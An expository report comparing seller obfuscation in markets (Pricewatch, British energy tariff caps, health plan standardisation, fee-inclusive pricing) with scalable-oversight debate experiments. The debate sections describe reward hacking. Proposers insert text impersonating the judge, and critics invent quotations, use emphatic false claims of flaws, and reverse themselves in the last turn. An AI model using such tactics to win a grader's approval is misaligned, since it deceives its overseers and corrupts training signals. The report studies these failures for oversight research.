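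Letting the buyer reason longer did not solve the problem. In 12 of the scenarios, a buyer that could use up to 8,192 tokens chose the best option 87% of the time, slightly more often than the calculator buyer. Yet its gain after sellers responded could be as low as −4, compared with 18 for the calculator buyer and 33 for the buyer with the correct totals. A buyer that used the 8,192-token limit in about 23% of decisions and a 256-token limit in the rest used about as many tokens as one with a fixed limit of 1,024, but its gain was −48, compared with −14 for the fixed limit. A judge that examines a few debates closely and skims the others could have the same weakness, because the skimmed debates may still make obfuscation worthwhile.

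These results need some caution. The advantage of knowing the totals could be zero, since it ranged from −13 to 34 units when the analysis was repeated with different random samples of the 48 scenarios. The sellers could not set a markup below zero, and the correct totals cost nothing to produce. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and a larger one would probably misread fewer contracts, but greater accuracy on a fixed set of offers would not guarantee good outcomes once sellers had adapted to the model.

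### Memory modules on a price-comparison site

Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied how online sellers respond when comparing prices becomes easy. They looked at Pricewatch, a site that listed computer parts from dozens of small shops, with the cheapest first, and collected hourly prices for memory modules from May 2000 to May 2001. One retailer also gave them sales and cost data for its two websites, each of which sold a low-, medium- and high-quality version of every module.

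Shops soon found ways to avoid competing on the listed price. When Pricewatch ranked offers by price without shipping, some charged $1 for a module and $40 to send it. Pricewatch then limited the standard shipping fee to $11, but one shop warned that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Some shops offered no warranty and kept 20% of the price when a buyer returned a module. Others made the advertised price hard to find or gave it only over the phone, where buyers had to wait on hold or listen to a sales pitch. On one site, buyers had to untick several extras to get the module they wanted, then choose from a long list of delivery options. Next-day delivery cost $45.96 more than standard delivery, although it cost the shop only about $20 more.

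The most popular tactic was to advertise a low-quality module at a very low price and then persuade visitors to buy a better one. Demand for the advertised module was so sensitive to price that, for one type of module, a 1% price rise would have cut a site's sales by about 25%. Falling from first to seventh on the list cut a site's sales of the low-quality module by 83%. It also cut sales of the medium- and high-quality modules by 66% and 51%, although the list did not show their prices.

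This last result could mean that buyers looked at only a few sites, or that shops with cheap basic modules also had cheap better ones. To tell which, Ellison and Ellison looked at people who bought a better module from one of the retailer's two sites. The sites sold identical products, so a buyer who knew all the prices had no reason to care which site had the cheaper basic module. But a site's place on the list for basic modules influenced these buyers about as much as the price of the module they bought, so they had evidently not compared all the prices.

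Competition kept the retailer's markups on low-quality modules between −2.5% and 4.3% of the price, but markups were 16% to 20% on medium-quality modules and 24% to 27% on high-quality ones. The average markup was about 12%. If the retailer had sold only one product, demand this sensitive to price would have allowed a markup of only 3% to 6%.

Ellison and Ellison explain why shops stopped cutting the price of the basic module before they had competed away the profits on better ones. A lower price mainly attracts bargain hunters, who rarely pay for an upgrade. When one of the retailer's sites was first on the list for the larger modules, 63% of the modules it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. If a shop made nothing on a basic module and $20 on a better one, it would earn an average of $13 per customer in tenth place but only $7.40 in first. Because the extra customers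 bring in less profit, shops have less reason to cut the price.

This explanation works without anyone being confused, because shops in Ellison and Ellison's model earn more by advertising an inferior product even when buyers correctly predict the price of the upgrade. Some of the real products were inferior for no good reason. Some poor modules cost shops only $1 or $2 less than decent ones, and the cheapest processors came without a fan, even though a beginner who tried to attach one might ruin a $200 chip.

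An honest shop had little chance of breaking this pattern. If it advertised a decent module on reasonable terms, dozens of cheaper offers would appear above it, and many buyers would never see its offer. Gabaix and Laibson's honest hotel, by contrast, fails because travellers hear its warning but still prefer the hotel with hidden fees. Pricewatch itself was better placed to fight obfuscation because it did not sell the modules and could change the rules of the list.

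Shops could mislead automated price comparison. When Ellison and Ellison searched Yahoo! Shopping for a memory module in 2001, the five results listed as cheapest came from shops that had led the search engine to read their prices as zero. Their real prices were 50% to 100% above the best price on Pricewatch, and were easy to see for anyone who clicked through to the shop.

### Confusion or taste

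Buyers who paid more for a better memory module may have been confused, or they may have wanted a reliable product with a warranty. Ellison and Ellison could measure the markup but not what the upgrade was worth to each buyer. Their estimates also rely on data from one retailer and on the assumption that its price changes did not follow changes in demand. When they relaxed this assumption, the main results held but most of the other estimates became imprecise.

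Célérier and Vallée (2017) studied the structured products that European banks sell to ordinary investors. Jin and colleagues summarise the results as showing that more complex products were more expensive and worse for consumers, which fits deliberate obfuscation. But a complex product may cost more to design or appeal to people who want an unusual kind of bet, so a poor return alone does not prove that the buyer misunderstood it.

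Studies of hidden fees come closer to an experiment because the product stays the same while the display changes. Jin and colleagues describe a study by Blake and others of an online ticket platform that stopped showing its fees at the start and added them only at payment. Buyers became more likely to buy more tickets and pay higher prices. Their taste for concerts is unlikely to have depended on when the fees appeared. Research on sales taxes similarly found that shoppers responded much less to a tax when the list price left it out, although the tax rate was well known.

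In some markets, taste cannot explain buyers' choices. One study, cited by Jin and colleagues, covered 23,894 employees of an American company whose health plans differed only in their premiums and how they shared costs. Most employees chose a plan that was worse than another available plan, however much care they needed. Their excess spending was equivalent to 24% of their premiums. Electricity is another test because it is the same whoever supplies it. Kalayci and Potters cite research finding that British households that switched suppliers gained only a quarter to a half of what they could have, and that 20% to 30% of them ended up with a worse deal.

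Both results show that buyers make expensive mistakes, but not that sellers caused them. Electricity tariffs and health plans may be complicated for other reasons, such as regulation or cost. The laboratory studies are stronger evidence that sellers cause mistakes, because their sellers chose the complexity and could gain from it only through buyers' mistakes.

Clearer information does not always correct these mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, people in index fund experiments often failed to choose the lowest fees even when researchers made the fees easier to find. In a field experiment with payday loans, showing borrowers how their fees would add up over time worked better, perhaps because they didn't have to do the sum themselves.

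### How the models' predictions fared

The evidence best supports the idea that competition lowers only the prices buyers compare, a prediction found in different forms in Diamond's and Spiegler's models. Shops on Pricewatch competed on the price of the advertised module and earned their profit on the others. The laboratory markets also support the link between confusion and higher prices in Carlin's model and in Piccione and Spiegler's.

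Carlin also predicts that the sellers with the highest prices will choose complexity. Kalayci (2015), in *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, tested this with two sellers of an identical product, who each chose a price and a tariff with one, two or three parts. When he programmed the buyers to behave as Carlin assumes, the expensive sellers did choose complex tariffs more often. With human buyers, the evidence for this pattern was weaker, although prices were still higher than with computerized buyers that never made mistakes. Carlin's model may therefore be right about how sellers respond to the kind of confused buyer it assumes, but less accurate about how people become confused.

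The predictions of Grossman's and Milgrom's disclosure models failed in an experiment by Jin and colleagues that met most of the models' conditions. Senders could not lie, clear reports were free, and receivers knew the senders' motives, yet most reports were not simple. Buyers in Ellison and Wolitzky's model know how much delay to expect and are not fooled on average. Receivers in the experiment had the information to reason the same way but still guessed too high. A theory of debate may therefore fail if it relies on the judge to draw the right conclusion from a debater's choice to be obscure.

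Ellison and Wolitzky's main mechanism, in which a long visit makes the next one more tiring, has less direct evidence. Pricewatch's shops did waste buyers' time, but Ellison and Ellison did not measure how long people waited or whether waiting stopped them from looking further. The laboratory buyers had fixed time limits and could see every offer at once, so their difficulty was understanding the offers rather than finding them.

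The case of a single seller is also unsettled. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, a monopolist gains nothing from obfuscation. In an experiment by Sitzia and Zizzo (cited by Kalayci and Potters, and by Jin and colleagues), a lone seller offered either simple or complicated lotteries. Buyers bought more of the complicated ones, although the seller did not charge more for them. Since the researchers decided which lotteries were complicated, the experiment does not show whether a monopolist would choose complexity. The result does suggest that complexity can attract buyers as well as tire them, so a lone proposer might also win a judge's approval by sounding complicated.

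The models' predictions differ most on what happens when more sellers enter, and the experiments can't show which is right because Kalayci's markets and the AI buyer experiment all had exactly two sellers. On Pricewatch, obfuscation was widespread among dozens of shops, but there was no similar market with fewer shops to compare it with. The closest thing to a comparison arose by accident in the autumn of 2000, when a few retailers found an obscure supplier that sold the larger memory modules far below the usual wholesale price. For two months, six or fewer shops were really competing, and the retailer in Ellison and Ellison's data sold its basic module for about $10 above cost. Its markup was higher while it had fewer rivals, but the episode doesn't show whether those shops obfuscated more or less.

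## Experiments that train AI debaters against a weaker judge

The shops on Pricewatch tried different tricks and kept the ones that sold memory modules. Reinforcement learning shapes AI debaters in a similar way, by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. If another AI model gives the reward, debaters may learn judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of making correct arguments.

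In training runs from 2023 and 2024, researchers asked a question about a story and gave each debater one of two answers to defend. These experiments could test whether training made debaters more useful to a judge, but not whether it led a model to find better answers of its own. In several experiments from 2026, the proposer writes its own answers and the researchers check how often they are right.

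### What a critic adds to training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as a frozen judge. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

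In the simplest set-up, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The debate set-up added a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The same model played the proposer and the critic. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third set-up replaced the judge with a program that compared each answer with the correct one, to give a rough upper limit on what training could achieve. The other two set-ups used the correct answers only to measure progress.

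Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to insert remarks written to look as if they came from the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge was frozen, so it never learned to ignore these remarks. Meanwhile, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

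Judge hacking also transferred easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the proposer that faced the answer checker did much better on practised problems than on new ones, and the gap was smaller for the proposer that faced the judge. They suggest that exploiting one weakness in a judge may work on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

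With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling:

| Who provided the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate therefore gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, about 45% of the gap. This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the gap is narrow. If the answer checker's true peak were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The researchers ran the answer checker only once, but did three runs without a critic and four with a critic. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the result by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

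Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Developers would use an AI judge mainly on tasks where they don't know the right answers, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. The table understates this advantage because it shows the proposer without a critic at its best point in training, which the researchers could identify only by checking the answers.

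### The limit on the critic's words

The benefits of debate depended on limiting how much text the critic could show the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word, and got similar results under all three. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Without a limit, the critic's answers grew much longer in preliminary runs and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy then collapsed. If the critic almost always wins, the proposer earns nearly the same reward for correct and incorrect solutions, so it has little to learn from.

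Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Even with the word limit, the critic used bold text and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Some of its criticisms identified real gaps, but others were quibbles, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

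The rewards affected the debaters' behavior more than the instructions did. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving the same way under both sets of instructions. Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give wrong answers, but during training these proposers' accuracy reached a peak similar to that of normally instructed proposers.

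Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic. They would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so the critic's arguments matter only through their effect on training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. But they don't find the critic's judge hacking reassuring, and they worry that the word limit may also stop it from explaining subtle errors.

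The 150-word limit applied to the critic's attack and to any rebuttal, but not to the proposer's original solution, so it wouldn't stop a proposer from writing an obfuscated argument. A critic can name one faulty step in that space, but may not have room to explain why a long chain of plausible steps fails.

A smaller project on competition mathematics, published in July 2026, found a similar problem. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the frozen judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Proposals became more accurate, and with this judge, proposers trained in debates ended up more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained with an answer checker. But the critic learned to attack proposals with harsh, spurious criticism. In a longer version with two turns for each side, it learned to first call a proposal correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when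 the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct proposals. These results come from one random seed, so another run could look different.

Proposals could improve while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same question, so the proposer can learn as long as correct attempts do better than incorrect ones. Suppose half the proposals are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones, which makes it right 85% of the time. If the critic's attacks reduce these rates to 20% and 5%, the judge is right only 57.5% of the time, but a correct proposal is still four times as likely to win as an incorrect one. The gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 15, so learning should be slower and more affected by chance.

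Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the July project's problems. They think this is why the project limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

### Judges that summarise the critic

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training the debaters. A stronger model proposed an answer to a coding problem or logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the answer. The judge did better after a debate than after hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and debate made no difference in the other two.

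*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 score, which weights its performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. A judge that accepted every answer from a proposer who was right 60.8% of the time would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer only | Proposer argues alone | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
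|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
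| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes because debate beat a proposer arguing alone. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so debate only undid the harm from letting the proposer argue for itself. Debate beat a judge who saw only the answer by about five points or more in four cases.

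Elasky and colleagues describe the dividing line as a threshold of judge ability, but this ability isn't skill at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, and debate raised its score by 14 points. gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems but gained nothing from debate on them. In the first paper, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. Elasky and colleagues call this condition a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. In the reviewed cases where gpt-oss-20B judged the code correctly, it had verified the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, because it summarised the criticism instead.

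Better judges may also have followed the critic too readily. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases a judge labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that much of debate's benefit probably comes from a stronger critic whose verdict the judge accepts without scrutiny. Such deference can work while the critic is free to agree with a correct answer, but it is a poor basis for training a critic that is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer. One commenter called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" because the critic was not an opponent, and the researchers accepted that it was not adversarial.

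Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges when they assigned the debaters opposite sides, although debate had helped in their human experiment. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

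*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests a different approach for weak judges, in which two AI advisers resolve their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the consensus. For one pair of advisers, this did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. A weak judge may find an agreement easier to follow than an argument between experts. But cooperation also removes each adviser's reason to expose the other's mistakes, which is a serious disadvantage if both would benefit from the same error.

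### Choosing the best of many answers

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment studied what training would reward by using best-of-N selection, which means generating many answers and picking the ones the judge rated highest. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first.

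Suppose the judge ranks 50 solutions, and a researcher draws ten at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-ranked. The chance of keeping one of the judge's top five is 1 − (45/50)¹⁰, or 65%, compared with 10% for a single random draw. Selecting solutions this way quickly shows whether the ones the judge prefers are correct.

The study covered 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. When the outputs the judge preferred were selected without a critic, the proposer won more often on the programming problems but became less accurate. The same selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on programming and Lean. Letting the proposer rebut the critic raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

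Choosing the strongest critiques and rebuttals, rather than typical ones, made no measurable difference overall. This does not fit well with the original case for debate, which relies on both players improving through self-play. Arcadia does not claim that self-play is useless, because its method could miss a small benefit, and choosing among ten attempts optimizes an answer less than a long training run would. In a follow-up comment, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's score over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique usually helped little.

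Kenton and colleagues found that a critic did need training. In preliminary runs, proposers trained against a frozen critic did no better than those trained without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The two findings may be compatible, because a proposer in best-of-N selection can only choose from answers it already tends to give, while a proposer in training can learn new ways to get past a frozen critic.

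### Why extra rounds helped only sometimes

The experiments seem to disagree about whether a debate should continue after the first criticism:

- Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a rebuttal helped so much that the proposer nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with one critique.
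- Arcadia found that a rebuttal helped on two kinds of task and hurt on the third.
- Elasky and colleagues found little difference between a full debate and a single critique. In the table above, the full debate scored between two points more and five points less.
- In the July project, an extra round gave the critic an opportunity for its late reversals.

The judge's strength explains part of the difference. The normal judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment worked through the mathematics itself, so it had less need for a reply. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. But the judge's strength can't be the whole explanation, because Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges gained nothing from rebuttals, and Arcadia's results on the programming problems hardly changed when it let its judge reason before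 deciding.

A second difference, which the researchers don't discuss, is the kind of error a rebuttal had to correct. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for defeating every solution, and Arcadia forbade its critic to concede. Under either rule, a correct answer faces false accusations, which the proposer can expose if it speaks again. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, and it erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. A proposer has no reason to correct a critic that wrongly agrees with it, so more rounds are unlikely to help.

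The order of speaking probably matters too. The proposer had the last word in the rebuttal experiments by Kenton and Arcadia, and the critic had it in the July project. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote their rebuttals at the same time. Having the last word can help honest or dishonest debaters. On Lean, rebuttals made the proposer win more often but made its proofs less accurate, perhaps because a confident defence of a broken proof persuaded a judge who could not run the proof checker.

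Elasky and colleagues also measured only the judge's verdicts, and they point out that speeches that don't change a verdict could still be useful in training. Their results are therefore a reason to leave out rebuttals when grading answers, but not necessarily during training.

### What kind of failures these were

The failures in these experiments were mostly simpler than obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly locate:

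| Tactic | Who used it | What the judge could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text, capitals and claims of an irrefutable flaw | Critic | Ignore the emphasis and check the claim |
| Remarks pretending to come from the judge | Proposer | Disregard them |
| Invented quotations and arithmetic errors | Critic | Reread the solution |
| Quibbles about the wording of the question | Critic | Ask whether they affect the answer |
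| Agreement followed by a late attack | Critic | Compare the two turns |

Most of these tactics resemble salience effects in markets, where buyers respond to what a seller makes prominent. The ticket buyers who paid more when fees appeared late could have added up the total, and the judge could have reread the solution. The critic draws the judge's attention to one step, as an advertisement draws a buyer's attention to one part of a contract. Liu and colleagues found that people are also susceptible to such tactics. Inventing quotations goes further than salience because it is lying. Grossman's seller could not lie, whereas only the chance that the judge would check could stop these critics from doing so.

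Two of Arcadia's programming examples show how loosely the judge checked. In the first, a program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula from one example, and it gives 6 for a star with two points around the centre. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 and decided that the formula matched by accident, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the proposer no chance.

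The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the two points. After that, each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more moves on average. The winning critique picked an example on which the formula does fail, but its own answer was also wrong. Arcadia uses this pair to show that stronger critics are better at calculating counterexamples. The pair also shows that a definite number can persuade a judge even when it is incorrect.

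The second example comes closest to a flaw that nobody could find. A program had to choose the cheapest mix of two machines for a factory, and even the strongest critique failed to produce a case where it went wrong. Arcadia concluded that finding one was beyond the critic's ability, but a failing case is easy to check by hand. In one such case, the first machine makes 2 items and costs 3, the second makes 3 items and costs 4, and the budget is 12. Three of the second machine make 9 items for exactly 12, but the program answers 8 because its search discards that option too early.

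The critic suspected the right part of the program and used these two machines in an example, but it miscalculated one of the costs as 7 instead of 10. It also had to write its criticism without reasoning privately first. Finding the flaw was therefore hard for this critic under these conditions, but feasible. A critic that could run the program on small cases would probably have found it quickly.

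None of these studies was built to detect obfuscated arguments, and even Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate did not measure them. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern "does not directly apply" to their experiments because their protocol differs from the one in the theory. A more important reason is probably that the answers in their tasks are short, so a program can check them and there is little room for a hidden flaw. None of the training runs required the proposer to break its answer into smaller claims over many rounds, as the physics debates did. If a proposer can win by impersonating the judge, training also puts little pressure on it to learn anything more elaborate.

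One experiment by Kenton and colleagues leaves the question slightly open. They trained a critic with access to the correct answers. When they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was right, it became reasonably accurate. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade. But a critic would have the same difficulty with an obfuscated argument, even if it knew the solution was wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the critic to mark the faulty step and check whether it marked the right one.

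## Rules that standardise products and debates

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was useful only when it had a word limit. Regulators have similarly limited sellers by capping how many offers they can make or standardising how they state prices. These rules are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether forced simplicity stops obfuscation.

### Britain's cap on energy tariffs

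British households can buy identical gas and electricity from dozens of suppliers, yet many pay far more than they need to. Ofgem, the energy regulator, blamed this partly on complicated tariffs. In *The Retail Market Review* (2013), it announced rules to "strip away unnecessary complexity in tariff choices". Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later examined the rules as part of an inquiry into the energy market. The CMA's *Appendix 8.2*, from 2015, describes the main ones:

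- A supplier could offer at most four tariffs for each fuel, in each region and for each type of meter.
- Each tariff had to consist of a standing charge, which is a fixed daily amount, and a price per unit. The unit price could vary with the time of day but not with how much energy the household used.
- Suppliers could give only two cash discounts, one for buying both fuels and one for managing the account online. They had to state these in pounds per year and offer the same amount on every tariff.
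- Bills had to show the supplier's cheapest tariff and how much the household would save by moving to it.

Ofgem surveyed about 6,000 customers in spring 2014 and a similar number a year later:

| Customers who | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched supplier in the past year | 14% | 13% |
| Thought there was too much choice | 32% | 30% |
| Found it easy to compare tariffs | 37% | 38% |
| Found it difficult to compare tariffs | 39% | 36% |

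The surveys probably miss some of the effect, because several rules were already in force by spring 2014 and some suppliers had simplified their tariffs even earlier. SSE, for example, cut its tariffs from 68 to four in 2012. But if complexity had been the main obstacle, the change would probably have been larger than three points.

Stephen Littlechild, an economist who gave evidence to the inquiry, doubted that complexity was the obstacle. He pointed out that in another Ofgem survey, no one who had not switched gave complicated tariffs as their reason. Customers who did want to switch mostly used price-comparison websites. One supplier argued that these customers look only at the first page of results, so it makes no difference to them whether 50 or 5,000 uncompetitive tariffs follow.

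The cap also did little to reduce the number of tariffs on the market. A supplier with four gas and four electricity tariffs could combine them in 16 ways, then vary the price by payment method. Littlechild counted 480 tariffs in each region. According to figures from the supplier First Utility, reported by Utility Week, there were 400 tariffs from 13 suppliers in 2011 and 873 from 43 suppliers in late 2016, some months after Ofgem stopped enforcing the cap. The average number of tariffs per supplier fell from 31 to 20, but the number of suppliers more than tripled.

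Some useful tariffs disappeared. Littlechild noted that suppliers chose to keep their most popular and profitable ones. E.ON withdrew StayWarm because the rules no longer let it renew these contracts automatically. The tariff had let about 198,000 customers pay a fixed amount for the year however cold the winter was. Five of the six largest suppliers removed tariffs for renewable energy. Five also dropped discounts for paying on time, which had been worth £30 a year to British Gas customers who bought both fuels.

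Households that used little energy could lose from the ban on unit prices that varied with consumption. Suppose a tariff has no standing charge, and the first 900 units a year cost 20p each and the rest 10p. A household that uses 3,000 units a year pays £390, and would still pay £390 if the supplier switched to a standing charge of £90 a year and a flat price of 10p per unit. But a household that uses only 500 units would pay £140 instead of £100.

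Suppliers also found ways around the rules. White labels, brands that sell another company's energy under their own name, did not count towards the cap if they had existed before March 2013. British Gas could sell four tariffs of its own and four more as Sainsbury's Energy. EDF Energy complained that suppliers with white labels could offer new customers cheap deals under the other brand without mentioning them on existing customers' bills. Ofgem planned to close this gap from October 2015. Another supplier complained that its rivals could avoid advertising their cheapest tariffs by sending bills less often.

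About 34% of customers remembered seeing the message about the cheapest tariff, and a quarter of those, or 8.5% of all customers, said they had changed tariff as a result. The rule covered what suppliers had to tell customers rather than what they could sell. But the supplier RWE warned that it might weaken competition, because a customer who had moved to a cheaper tariff with the same supplier might save only about £50 by leaving, instead of £200.

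In 2016, the CMA's *Energy final report summary* concluded that the cap, the ban on complex tariffs and the limits on discounts harmed competition. The rules left suppliers less room to design new tariffs or respond to a rival's discount, and stopped comparison websites from negotiating exclusive deals. The CMA estimated that customers of the six largest suppliers had overpaid by an average of £1.4 billion a year from 2012 to 2015, and by almost £2 billion in 2015. Simpler tariffs had therefore not solved the problem, though the overpayment had other causes and does not show that the rules raised prices.

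Ofgem stopped enforcing the cap in April 2016 and, as its *Modification of electricity and gas supply licences* (2016) explains, formally removed it that November. Until it had written new rules on information, it expected suppliers to make sure that customers could compare tariffs and were not misled, a shift from a rule about the form of tariffs to one about results. Some respondents feared that removing the cap would make customers less likely to engage with the market. First Utility forecast 1,364 tariffs for 2017, according to City A.M.'s *A flood of new energy tariffs risks “bamboozling” customers*, but it had only multiplied the 2011 average per supplier by the current number of suppliers.

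*Competition Impacts of Energy Tariff Options* (2016) examines whether removing the cap would lead to innovation or just bring back the old market. Ofgem's *State of the energy market report 2018* (2018) reported that 19% of customers had switched supplier in the past year, up from 17% the year before, and that active customers had more choice than ever. But neither imposing the cap nor removing it did much for customers who weren't looking for a better deal. The report also found that 54% of customers were still on a default tariff, and that those on a standard variable tariff could save about £320 by switching to the cheapest one available.

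### Health plans with matching terms

A regulator can also make offers easier to compare without changing how many there are. Massachusetts did this in 2010 on its health insurance exchange, a marketplace where people choose among plans from competing insurers. Plans are hard to compare because many have both a deductible, which is the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes, and coinsurance, which is the patient's share of the costs after that. Suppose one plan has a deductible of $1,000 and coinsurance of 20%, and another has $750 and 25%. The second is cheaper for the patient if medical bills for the year come to less than $4,750, and the first is cheaper above that. Few people can predict their bills accurately enough to know which plan will be cheaper.

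Massachusetts made insurers use the same cost-sharing terms and changed how the exchange presented the plans. Ericson and Starc (2016), in *How product standardization affects choice*, found that buyers then chose more generous plans and different brands, but were no more sensitive to price. Changes in which plans were available explained most of the shift between brands, and changes in how much weight buyers gave to each feature explained most of the shift towards generous plans.

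The result for price does not fit well with models in which better comparison leads to stronger competition. In Piccione and Spiegler's market, a seller cuts its price because more buyers will notice. An insurer whose buyers have not become more responsive to price has no new reason to cut its price. Standardisation may still have been useful, since buyers may have had good reasons for wanting generous plans and may have understood them better. It is hard to say how much of the change came from the common terms and how much from the new presentation, although Ericson and Starc reproduced the main results in an experiment with hypothetical choices.

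Shorter menus can help buyers without making them better at choosing. Abaluck and Gruber found that people who chose from fewer health plans gave up less in potential savings. This was because longer menus contained worse plans on average, not because people chose less well from them.

Suppose an employee would pay $3,000, $3,200, $3,400, $3,900 or $4,500 a year under five plans, and picks one at random. The average cost is $3,600. If the employer removes the two most expensive plans, the average falls to $3,200, although the employee still picks at random. If the employer removes only the cheapest plan, the average rises to $3,750. The benefit of a shorter menu therefore depends on which plans are removed, and in the British energy market the suppliers made that choice.

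### Prices that include every compulsory fee

Total-price rules change the advertised price but not the product. Since May 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include all compulsory fees in any price they advertise. In April 2025, Britain banned drip pricing, the practice of adding compulsory fees one by one during a purchase.

Buyers on the ticket platform spent more when the fees appeared late, which is a reason to expect these rules to help. But the rules apply only to charges that a buyer cannot avoid. The hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example could still advertise its room for $80, because parking, phone calls and room service are optional. If their model is right, a ban on hidden compulsory fees gives sellers a reason to move more of the price into optional extras. Sellers on Pricewatch responded similarly when the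 site limited standard shipping fees.

### The tricks that debate rules closed

The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates also wrote its rules in response to particular tricks. Barnes and Christiano list them in the appendix to their December 2020 post.

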